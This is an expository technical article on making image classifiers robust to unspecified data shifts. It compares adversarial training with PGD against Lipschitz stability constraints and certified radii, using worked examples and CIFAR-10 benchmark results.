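# Robustness to unknown data shifts: stability constraints compared with training against a specified attack

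## What does it mean to be robust to a shift nobody has described?

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. The difference may come from fog, a dirty lens, file compression or a person who alters the input on purpose. A data shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. Designers can prepare for a shift they can describe. If they know a camera will be used in fog, for example, they can train the model on foggy pictures. Agnostic robustness is the harder goal of coping with types of change that nobody has specified. One approach is to choose a set of possible changes, search it for the most damaging ones and train on those. Another is to limit how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, whatever the cause.

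In *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, Usama and Chang (2018) trained a network on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images. The network classified one picture of a ship correctly with a confidence of 0.9999. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the pixels reduced that confidence to 0.56, and at 0.4 the network classified the picture as a bird.

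### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the answer changes abruptly when one class overtakes another. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a limit on a classifier's sensitivity therefore applies to its scores.

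An invented four-pixel image has brightness 0.6 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The "ship" score is the sum of the left column and the "bird" score is the sum of the right, so ship gets 1.1, bird gets 0.8, and the margin is 0.3. A perturbation, written δ, is a change to the input, here four numbers added to the pixels. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

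| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Ship score | Bird score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column −0.1, right column +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | bird |
| All four pixels −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | ship |
| Top left pixel −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | bird |

The shifts in the top two rows are the same size under every norm, but only one changes the answer, so a shift's effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

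An attack model is the set of perturbations that a defence is designed against. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call this a "threat model" and define it as a rule that gives every input a set of altered versions, including the original. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all perturbations whose size is at most some ε. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains the top two perturbations in the table but not the last, while an ℓ1 ball with ε = 0.4 contains all of them, so choosing a norm already involves an assumption about which perturbations can occur.

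### Worst-case, random and systematic disturbances

Suppose that each of the four pixels moves up or down by 0.1 on the toss of a coin. Only one of the sixteen possible patterns, the one in the table's top row, changes the classifier's label from ship to bird. Random noise of this size therefore produces the worst case one time in sixteen.

The gap between worst-case and random perturbations widens with the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the distance needed in a random direction. For an input of d numbers, the random distance is larger by a factor of about √d, provided that the boundary between the classes does not curve too sharply. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55. The paper also studies a mixed case, in which an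 adversary searches for the worst perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If the adversary controls only 1% of the directions, a perturbation ten times the worst-case size is enough to change the answer, and in a large image that can still be hard to see.

A systematic disturbance has a common cause that pushes many inputs in related ways. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test set built from fifteen common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Some are close to pure noise, such as the grain that appears in low light. Others have structure, such as motion blur from a fast-moving camera, frost on a lens, fog, and the block patterns of JPEG compression. The √d factor doesn't protect against a structured change such as a shadow, because its direction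 isn't random. In the four-pixel image, dimming every pixel equally has no effect on the classification, but a shadow that darkens both left-hand pixels by 0.2 changes the label from ship to bird, as it does for every ship image whose margin is below 0.4.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score corruption robustness as an average, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains under the worst small perturbation. A worst-case guarantee says that the answer stays the same for every perturbation δ in a given set, whatever caused the perturbation, so it covers a faulty sensor as well as a saboteur. Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for brevity but note that their mathematics doesn't require intent.

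A worst-case guarantee can be excessive, since small adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. It can also miss ordinary changes. Subtracting 0.1 from every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, darkens the image and produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5. *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dai and Mittal, 2022) uses an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 in an example of an attack model. A mild change in lighting may therefore fall far outside the set of perturbations a guarantee covers, even though that set includes much stranger ones.

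### What the designer knows

Dai and Mittal classify defences by what the designer knows about future perturbations. With full knowledge, the designer has the true perturbation function, either as a formula or as a procedure that returns a perturbed input on request. Most published defences assume full knowledge.

With partial knowledge, the designer has only a set of approximations. For instance, the designer may know that an attacker will make only changes that people cannot see, but nobody has a good formula for which changes those are. Or the designer may know the family of perturbations but not a parameter, as when a perturbation has bounded size but the norm that bounds it is unknown. Dai and Mittal also consider a designer with partial knowledge who can make a few queries to the real perturbation function, for example after a new attack is discovered.

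How far can examples replace a description? Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, worked this out for several kinds of access:

- In the most generous, the learner can consult a perfect attack procedure, which takes any predictor and any labelled example and either returns a damaging perturbation or confirms that none exists. Robust learning is then possible exactly when the class of predictors is "online learnable", meaning that a learner who sees examples one at a time makes only a bounded number of mistakes.
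- Real attack programs sometimes miss damaging perturbations. With an imperfect one, Montasser and colleagues can still guarantee a low error rate, but only against that same program, and only if it does not adapt.
- In a third arrangement the learner watches a live attacker and updates the predictor after each success. The guarantee is a cap on the total number of successes, so some of the harm comes first.

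All of these results need a source of the actual disturbance, before or during use. At the bottom of the scale, below anything in Dai and Mittal's classification, the designer has no formula, no family and no samples. A camera system shipped to a climate where nobody has tested it is roughly in this position, and agnostic robustness is aimed at it. (Learning theorists, Montasser and colleagues among them, also use "agnostic" in an unrelated sense, for problems in which no available predictor is perfect.)

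Dai and colleagues define foreseen and unforeseen adversaries by comparing the attack model used in training, S, with the set of perturbations that occur in use, T. If T lies inside S, the adversary is foreseen, and the worst-case loss over T cannot exceed the worst-case loss over S. If T strictly contains S, the adversary is unforeseen, and the worst-case loss over T is at least as large as the loss over S, but the definitions don't limit how much larger it can be. The set of foggy images and an ℓ∞ ball fit neither case, since each contains images that the other lacks. The framework still applies if T is the union of the two sets, but good performance on S alone then guarantees little about performance on T.

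### Constraints and penalties

A designer who cannot describe the disturbance can still control the model's response to it. The Lipschitz constant measures that response. It is the smallest number L such that the scores F never change by more than L times the change in the input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖ for every input x and every perturbation δ.

In the four-pixel example, with the ℓ2 norm on both sides, L is √2. The perturbation in the table's top row has size 0.2 and moves the pair of scores by 0.28, the most that any perturbation of that size can move them. The inequality depends only on the size of δ, so it holds whatever the perturbation's origin.

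*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews two ways to keep L small. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A stability constraint limits this constant by construction. For example, a designer can divide the matrix by its largest singular value, so that the layer's constant is at most 1 whatever happens in training. A chain of such layers also has a constant of at most 1, because its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. A sensitivity penalty instead adds the square of the largest singular value to the training loss with some weight, so that training balances low sensitivity against accuracy on the task. This discourages large output changes but doesn't rule them out.

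Some penalties check even less. Usama and Chang compare the network's output on each training image with its output on a noisy copy, and penalise the ratio of output change to input change where it exceeds a chosen limit. This tests the ratio only at training images and only in the directions the noise takes. In their best ResNet-20 result at a test noise of 0.3, which used noise of 0.25 in the penalty, accuracy rose from 38% to 63%, while accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% to 89%. With noise of 0.05 in the penalty, accuracy at the same test noise ranged from 32.5% to 42%, and several settings did worse than ordinary training. How well a penalty works against unknown distortions can therefore depend heavily on the distortion its designer chose for training.

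### The two strategies

Adversarial training begins with an attack model, which defines a set of allowed perturbations. For each training example, a procedure searches this set for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the model then learns from the perturbed example. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps and moves the perturbation back into the set whenever it leaves. Any disturbance that someone can program can serve as the attack. If the true disturbance is unknown, the designer trains on a substitute and hopes that the benefit carries over, an approach Dai and Mittal call perturbation modelling. The search is only approximate, and Brau and colleagues stress that adversarial training gives no guarantee about the resulting model.

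In the stability strategy, the designer limits the network's Lipschitz constant, L, and trains it to keep a large margin between its top two scores, so that a small change in the input cannot close the gap. The margin and L determine a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change. A large margin alone guarantees little, because an unconstrained network may lose it over a very short distance. Dai and Mittal list "enforcing smoothness" as the main alternative to perturbation modelling, though the methods they cite mostly use penalties rather than strict limits. They report that those methods significantly reduce accuracy on clean data, and they leave open which kind of smoothness to require when the perturbation is unknown.

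### What "agnostic" cannot mean

No method can protect a model against every conceivable shift. If a classifier gives at least two different answers, then for each input it gets right, there is another input that it answers differently. A shift that replaces the first with the second but keeps the original label reduces its accuracy to zero. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer avoids this, and it is useless. If the correct label changes with the input, as when an image of a ship is replaced by one of a bird, a classifier that keeps its original answer is wrong.

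Milder shifts can defeat a learner too. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners who have labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new setting, which is far more than an agnostic designer has. Even when the two input distributions are close and the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than a coin toss between two classes, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts. In later work on generalising to new settings, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) rules out guarantees for any predictor when training and test settings may differ arbitrarily, and *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) adds that tolerating some error does not remove the need for assumptions that connect the two settings.

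Even the assumption that a shift leaves the correct label unchanged needs checking. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, states this assumption explicitly and studies only shifts that satisfy it, such as a change of stain on a tissue slide that should not alter the diagnosis. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines what happens when the assumption fails inside a norm ball. Some small perturbations then change the true class, so a model that keeps its original prediction misclassifies the perturbed input.

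We can therefore compare the two strategies by asking which assumptions are weakest and most likely to hold. Adversarial training relies on the real disturbance resembling something in the set that the search explored. A stability constraint relies on the disturbance being small in the chosen norm relative to the margin. If both use the same norm ball, they rely on the disturbance falling in the same region. However, only the stability constraint bounds the change in scores, through the Lipschitz inequality, for perturbations that the search never visited or that are slightly larger than ε.

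## What does training against a specified attack guarantee?

On paper, adversarial training offers a strong guarantee. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and S for the attack model. The attacker maximizes the loss over S, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the maximum loss over S is below log 2, that probability stays above one half under every attack in S, so none of them can change the model's answer.

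The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Brau and colleagues note that for such networks, deciding exactly whether a damaging perturbation exists in a ball is NP-complete, so the computation can become infeasible as the network grows. Trainers therefore use an approximate search instead.

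### One training step

The search starts from a random perturbation inside the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how each pixel affects the loss, and then moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel's total change now exceeds ε, the projection cuts it back to ε. For an ℓ∞ ball, one round of PGD is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient), −ε, +ε).

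After a set number of search rounds, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed input and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The next training step needs a new search because the updated weights are vulnerable to different perturbations.

The four-pixel ship shows the search at work. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the loss rises when the left-hand pixels darken and the right-hand pixels brighten:

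| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Ship score minus bird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Round 1 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.09 |
| Round 2 | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.01 |
| Round 3 | −0.07 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Round 4 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Four rounds of the search easily reach the worst perturbation in the ball here because the scores are linear and the gradient's signs never change. In a deep network the signs change from point to point, and the search can stop at a local maximum. The search also adds a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the common ten-round search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary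 one.

### Why there is no certificate

The loss on any perturbation the search returns is at most the true maximum. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and this bound can fall while the worst-case loss stays high.

To test how close PGD comes to finding the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different local maxima, which were far apart but had very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well. They reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, now lists its accuracy as 44.04% under a stronger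 attack.

Training with a search that uses less computation can fail completely. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead of many small ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained against FGSM at an ℓ∞ radius of 12/255 kept 80% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but had 0% under a stronger attack within the same radius. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that even the strongest fast training set-up its authors know of avoids it only half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided the collapse and reached about 50% accuracy at radius 8/255.

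Testing has the same weakness as training. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tested, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The standard test is AutoAttack, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as four attacks with restarts and variable stopping rules. At the same perturbation radius, one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under fifty rounds of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

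AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so RobustBench separately lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. For a 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy falls from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under the strongest known attack. For a 2021 defence that adds a block designed for stability to an adversarially trained network, it falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reuse perturbations made against the original network. Describing a defence as "stable" therefore doesn't rule out undiscovered weaknesses unless a proven bound supports the description. The leaderboard also includes a small network with a formal proof of robustness, whose proven accuracy of 32.24% is close to the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack.

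In all these cases, the damaging perturbation lay inside the ball that the designers had chosen. Better search or a proof can deal with such perturbations, but not with disturbances outside the ball. For example, the shadow that darkens both left-hand pixels of the ship by 0.2 lies outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, so even a perfect search of that ball would miss it.

### The linear case

For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact formula, which shows what adversarial training does to a model's sensitivity. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the model's score is w·x + b. The answer is correct when y(w·x + b) is positive. A perturbation δ changes this quantity by y(w·δ), and Hölder's inequality limits the size of that change:

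|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ‖·‖p. The duals of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ respectively. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give a formula for the perturbation that reaches the limit, so the bound is exact:

min over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q.

With w = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and y = +1, the worst cases are:

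| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

The formula also gives the correct result for the ship example. The difference between the ship's two scores has weights of +1 and −1 on the four pixels, so the dual norm for an ℓ∞ ball is 4. The margin therefore falls by 0.4, from 0.3 to −0.1, which matches the value in the last round of the search.

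The usual losses decrease as y(w·x + b) increases, so a trainer can put the worst-case score directly into the loss instead of searching for the worst perturbation. Since ‖w‖q is the Lipschitz constant of the score when input changes are measured with ‖·‖p, adversarial training for this linear model is a sensitivity penalty with weight ε. However, the penalty is inside the loss, so with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) it has less effect on the weights for examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin.

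The choice of attack also decides which models the penalty favours. An ℓ2 attack gives the weight vectors w = (3, 4) and w = (5, 0) the same penalty, 5. An ℓ∞ attack gives them penalties of 7 and 5, so it favours the model that relies on one coordinate. An ℓ1 attack gives 4 and 5, so it favours the model that spreads its weight. A designer who guesses the wrong norm therefore trains towards the wrong kind of model, even if the search for the worst perturbation is perfect.

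### Deep networks

Over a small enough distance, a deep network's loss is nearly linear, and the gradient can take the place of w. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) proved that one-step adversarial training equals ordinary training plus a penalty of ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, up to terms of order ε². Because this penalty is an average over the data rather than a maximum, as a Lipschitz constant is, training can leave the loss very sensitive at a few points.

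Finlay and colleagues tried to address this with a second penalty on the largest gradient in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, one-step ℓ2 adversarial training cut the largest loss gradient they observed on test images from 85 to 32. Adding the penalty and a final layer that squashes the scores cut it to 9. The median distance an ℓ2 attack needed rose from 0.09 to 0.30 with adversarial training, and to 0.56 with all the measures.

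In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) observe that a small loss gradient can also mislead because it can result from a small loss, even when the scores change quickly. They instead penalise the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input coordinate. Their penalised loss is an upper bound on a linear approximation of the worst-case loss, but it can fall below the true worst case where the network isn't linear, so it doesn't provide a certificate either.

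Roth and colleagues extended the link to searches with many steps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, with a fixed Jacobian J. Each round of PGD multiplies by J on the forward pass and by its transpose on the backward pass. Repeating those two multiplications is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. PGD therefore finds the direction in which the scores are most sensitive, and training on the result reduces that sensitivity. Roth and colleagues call this "data-dependent operator norm regularization". The operator norm is the largest ℓq change in the scores that an input change of ℓp size 1 can cause in the linearised network. With ℓ2 on both sides, it is the largest singular value of J. A one-step search is a single round of the power method, which usually gives a poor estimate. Roth and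 colleagues use this to explain why one-step training protects badly against longer attacks.

The exact equivalence needs three conditions:

- The whole ball must fit inside one linear region.
- The step size must tend to infinity, so that each round keeps only the newest direction.
- The attack must maximise the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed scores, rather than the usual cross-entropy loss.

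Outside these conditions the match is approximate, though it appears close in experiments. After adversarial training, the Jacobian stayed nearly constant across balls of the size used in training. Roth and colleagues also trained networks with the explicit penalty, and these were as accurate under a ten-step attack as adversarially trained networks.

They found that adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around real test images but had no effect around random points in the input space. It therefore makes the network less sensitive near the data, but a shift that moves inputs far from the data can put them where the network is as sensitive as before. They also found that a global penalty on the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which doesn't depend on the data, had almost no effect on robustness when tuned to the same clean accuracy. This is evidence against weak global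 penalties, but it doesn't settle how a strict limit on the Lipschitz constant would perform, particularly in a network trained for large margins.

### The present record and its cost

The best result on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their network correctly classifies 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% after AutoAttack perturbs them. Training used 300 million images from a generative model, compared with 50,000 in the original training set, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

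*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) later appeared to beat this network by adding an operation to it that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. It reported 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust model on that basis. But the operation is flat around the average, so gradients vanish there and gradient-based attacks become less effective. An attack that substitutes a smooth approximation for the operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. RobustBench likewise lowers the result on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%. In April 2026 the leaderboard still ranked the original network first.

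Checking robustness claims is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports that a full AutoAttack run takes about 115 and 177 hours on the top two CIFAR-10 models.

Training against a specified attack also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at this radius average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Across the whole CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, robust models average 12.0 points below the best standard model and 7.6 points below standard models of the same or a similar design.

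More computation would help, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their record run used. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Extrapolating this far from one family of networks could be badly wrong, and better algorithms could change the curve. Still, the estimate gives little reason to expect that scaling up the current method will solve even this small benchmark.

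Some of the remaining error may be impossible to fix within this attack model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object or showed a different one. Without those images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small panel. Preliminary results from the same team suggest that the search for attacks during training also produces invalid images, which would teach the network to keep the old label for an image it no longer fits.

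## What does a limit on sensitivity guarantee for a single input?

A limit on the Lipschitz constant replaces adversarial training's search for the worst perturbation with a short calculation. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a formula for computing a certified radius from this limit and the margin.

### The proof

Suppose a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L, with changes in both the input and the scores measured in the ℓ2 norm. The network assigns an input to class y with margin M, and adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the scores. Let a be the change in the score of y, and let b be the largest change, up or down, in any other score.

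1. The Lipschitz inequality limits the length of the whole list of score changes to L‖δ‖. The list includes both a and b, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².
2. No rival score rises by more than |b|, so the highest rival score rises by at most |b|, even if a different rival takes the lead.
3. The margin therefore falls by at most |a| + |b|.
4. For a given value of a² + b², the sum |a| + |b| is largest when |a| = |b|, and it then equals √2 times √(a² + b²). The margin therefore falls by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

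The answer stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so no perturbation can change it if

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image a score of 3.2 for "ship" and 1.1 for "bird", the runner-up. The margin is 2.1 and the certified radius is 2.1/√2, or about 1.48. At that distance, the worst perturbation lowers the ship score by 1.05 and raises the bird score by 1.05, which brings both to 2.15. A perturbation of length 1 cannot reduce the margin below about 0.69.

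The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. Brau and colleagues give the general factor as 2^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual norm. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because both scores can change by the full L‖δ‖.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest damaging perturbation, and for some classifiers it equals that distance. For example, the four-pixel classifier has L = √2 and the ship image has a margin of 0.3, so the radius is 0.15. Darkening both left-hand pixels and brightening both right-hand pixels by 0.075 each is a perturbation of length 0.15, and it makes the two scores equal. Longer perturbations can still be harmless, such as dimming all four pixels equally.

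### How this differs from testing with attacks

The proof uses only the length of δ, so the result holds whatever caused the change. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small network for large certified radii and reached a median radius of 1.02, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing a single pixel value moves the input by a distance of at most 1, so no one-pixel attack could succeed on more than half of the test images, even though training included no such attacks.

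The certificate also takes little computation. A program bounds L once, after training. For each new input, it runs the network once, subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, and divides the difference by √2 · L. The result is a distance within which the network's answer cannot change. It may be much shorter than the largest such distance, which can be infeasible to compute.

The gap between the certified radius and the smallest damaging perturbation depends on the network, and a valid certificate for an ordinarily trained network can be useless. In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for certification, the smallest damaging perturbation that an attack found was typically 1.72 times the certified radius. With ordinary training, the same network had a median certified radius of 0.012, while the attack typically needed a perturbation of 0.97. Most of that gap arose because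 the computed bound on L was about forty times too high.

Each input also gets its own radius. Four invented images, again with L = 1, illustrate this:

| Image | Ship score | Bird score | Answer | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A | 3.2 | 1.1 | ship | 2.1 | 1.48 |
| Ship B | 1.9 | 1.6 | ship | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Bird A | 0.8 | 2.0 | bird | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Bird B | 2.4 | 0.9 | ship | 1.5 | 1.06 |

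A system could use these radii while it runs, for example by passing Ship B to a person because the network's answer for it is fragile. Certified accuracy summarises the radii for a test set as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Here it is 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 75%. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. A loose bound on L makes certified accuracy too low.

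### Stable answers can be wrong

The network misclassifies Bird B, and its certificate guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 1.06 will change the wrong answer. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. Certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time.

Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if their training method requires an extremely large radius, its best solution is a useless classifier that always gives the same answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers.

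In use, a system usually receives only the disturbed image. The certificate still applies, because distance is the same in both directions. If the disturbed image has a certified radius of 1.48, any clean original within that distance would have received the same answer. However, the certificate doesn't measure how large the disturbance was, so the original may lie outside that radius.

### Why a large margin is not enough

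Brau and colleagues used one CIFAR-10 image to compare an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

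Multiplying all the scores by the same number can enlarge the margin, but it doesn't change the certified radius. Multiplying the ship's scores by ten raises the margin from 2.1 to 21, but it also raises L from 1 to 10, so the radius remains 1.48. The multiplication does raise the network's reported confidence in "ship", from 89% to more than 99.9999% if there are only two classes and the scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way. Chiron and colleagues make the same point about temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the scores by a constant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, but has no effect on the certified radius.

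The L used in the formula must be at least as large as the true constant. If the true constant in the ship example were 2, a program that assumed 1 would report a radius of 1.48 when the proof supports only 0.74. Finlay, Calder and colleagues warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018) that the largest gradient found on the training data can grossly underestimate L, because the true constant depends on every possible input. A designer therefore needs a proven upper bound, usually from an architecture that limits each layer.

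Software can also compute the constant incorrectly. The power method approaches a layer's largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes the value too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the code of a certifier called GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks produced damaging perturbations within that distance.

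### Random noise

The certificate assumes that the input changes in the worst direction, which random noise rarely takes. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number to every pixel value. If its standard deviation σ is 0.1 and the image has 3,072 values, the squares of the added numbers sum to about 30.7, so the noise has a length of about 5.5. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, explains that in d dimensions nearly all such vectors have a length close to σ√d. A certified radius of 1.48 therefore covers practically none of the noisy copies. At length 5.5, the worst-case formula would let the margin fall by 7.8, far more than the 2.1 available.

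Another theorem, Gaussian concentration, gives a much tighter limit on how far a score varies from one noisy copy to the next. Chen and Cai (2022), in *Lipschitz Concentration and Gaussian Comparison*, state it for noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rescaled to σ, it says that for any score f with Lipschitz constant L,

P( |f − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −t² / (2L²σ²) ).

With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, a score differs from its average by 0.3 or more in at most 2.2% of noisy copies. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use a related result that limits the variance of the score to L²σ².

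How can noise of length 5.5 move a score by only a few tenths? The usual argument, which Vershynin sets out, is geometric:

1. Consider all the noise vectors that leave the score at or below its median. Together they have a probability of at least one half.
2. Expand this set to include every vector within a distance t of it. Among sets with probability one half, the one that gains least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the centre.
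3. Expanding a half-space by 0.3, or three standard deviations, brings its probability to 99.87%. At least 99.87% of noise vectors therefore lie within 0.3 of one that leaves the score at or below its median.
4. Since L = 1, these vectors raise the score at most 0.3 above the median. The same argument limits how far it falls below.

The theorem doesn't limit how far noise can shift the average score from the clean score. The Lipschitz inequality allows a shift of up to L times the average length of the noise, which is at most Lσ√d, or 5.5. Two invented classifiers illustrate this. Both have L = 1 and give the clean image scores of 3.2 and 1.1. In the first, the scores depend only on how far the input moves along one fixed direction, where positive and negative noise cancel on average. In the second, the ship score falls by ‖δ‖/√2 and the bird score rises by the same amount, whatever the direction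 of the noise.

| Boundary between the classes | Certified radius | Average margin of "ship" under noise | Standard deviation of that margin | Answer under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.48 | 2.1 | 0.14 | almost always ship |
| A sphere around the image | 1.48 | −5.7 | 0.10 | almost always bird |

The flat boundary has the √d advantage against random noise that Fawzi and colleagues proved, but the spherical one curves too sharply for it.

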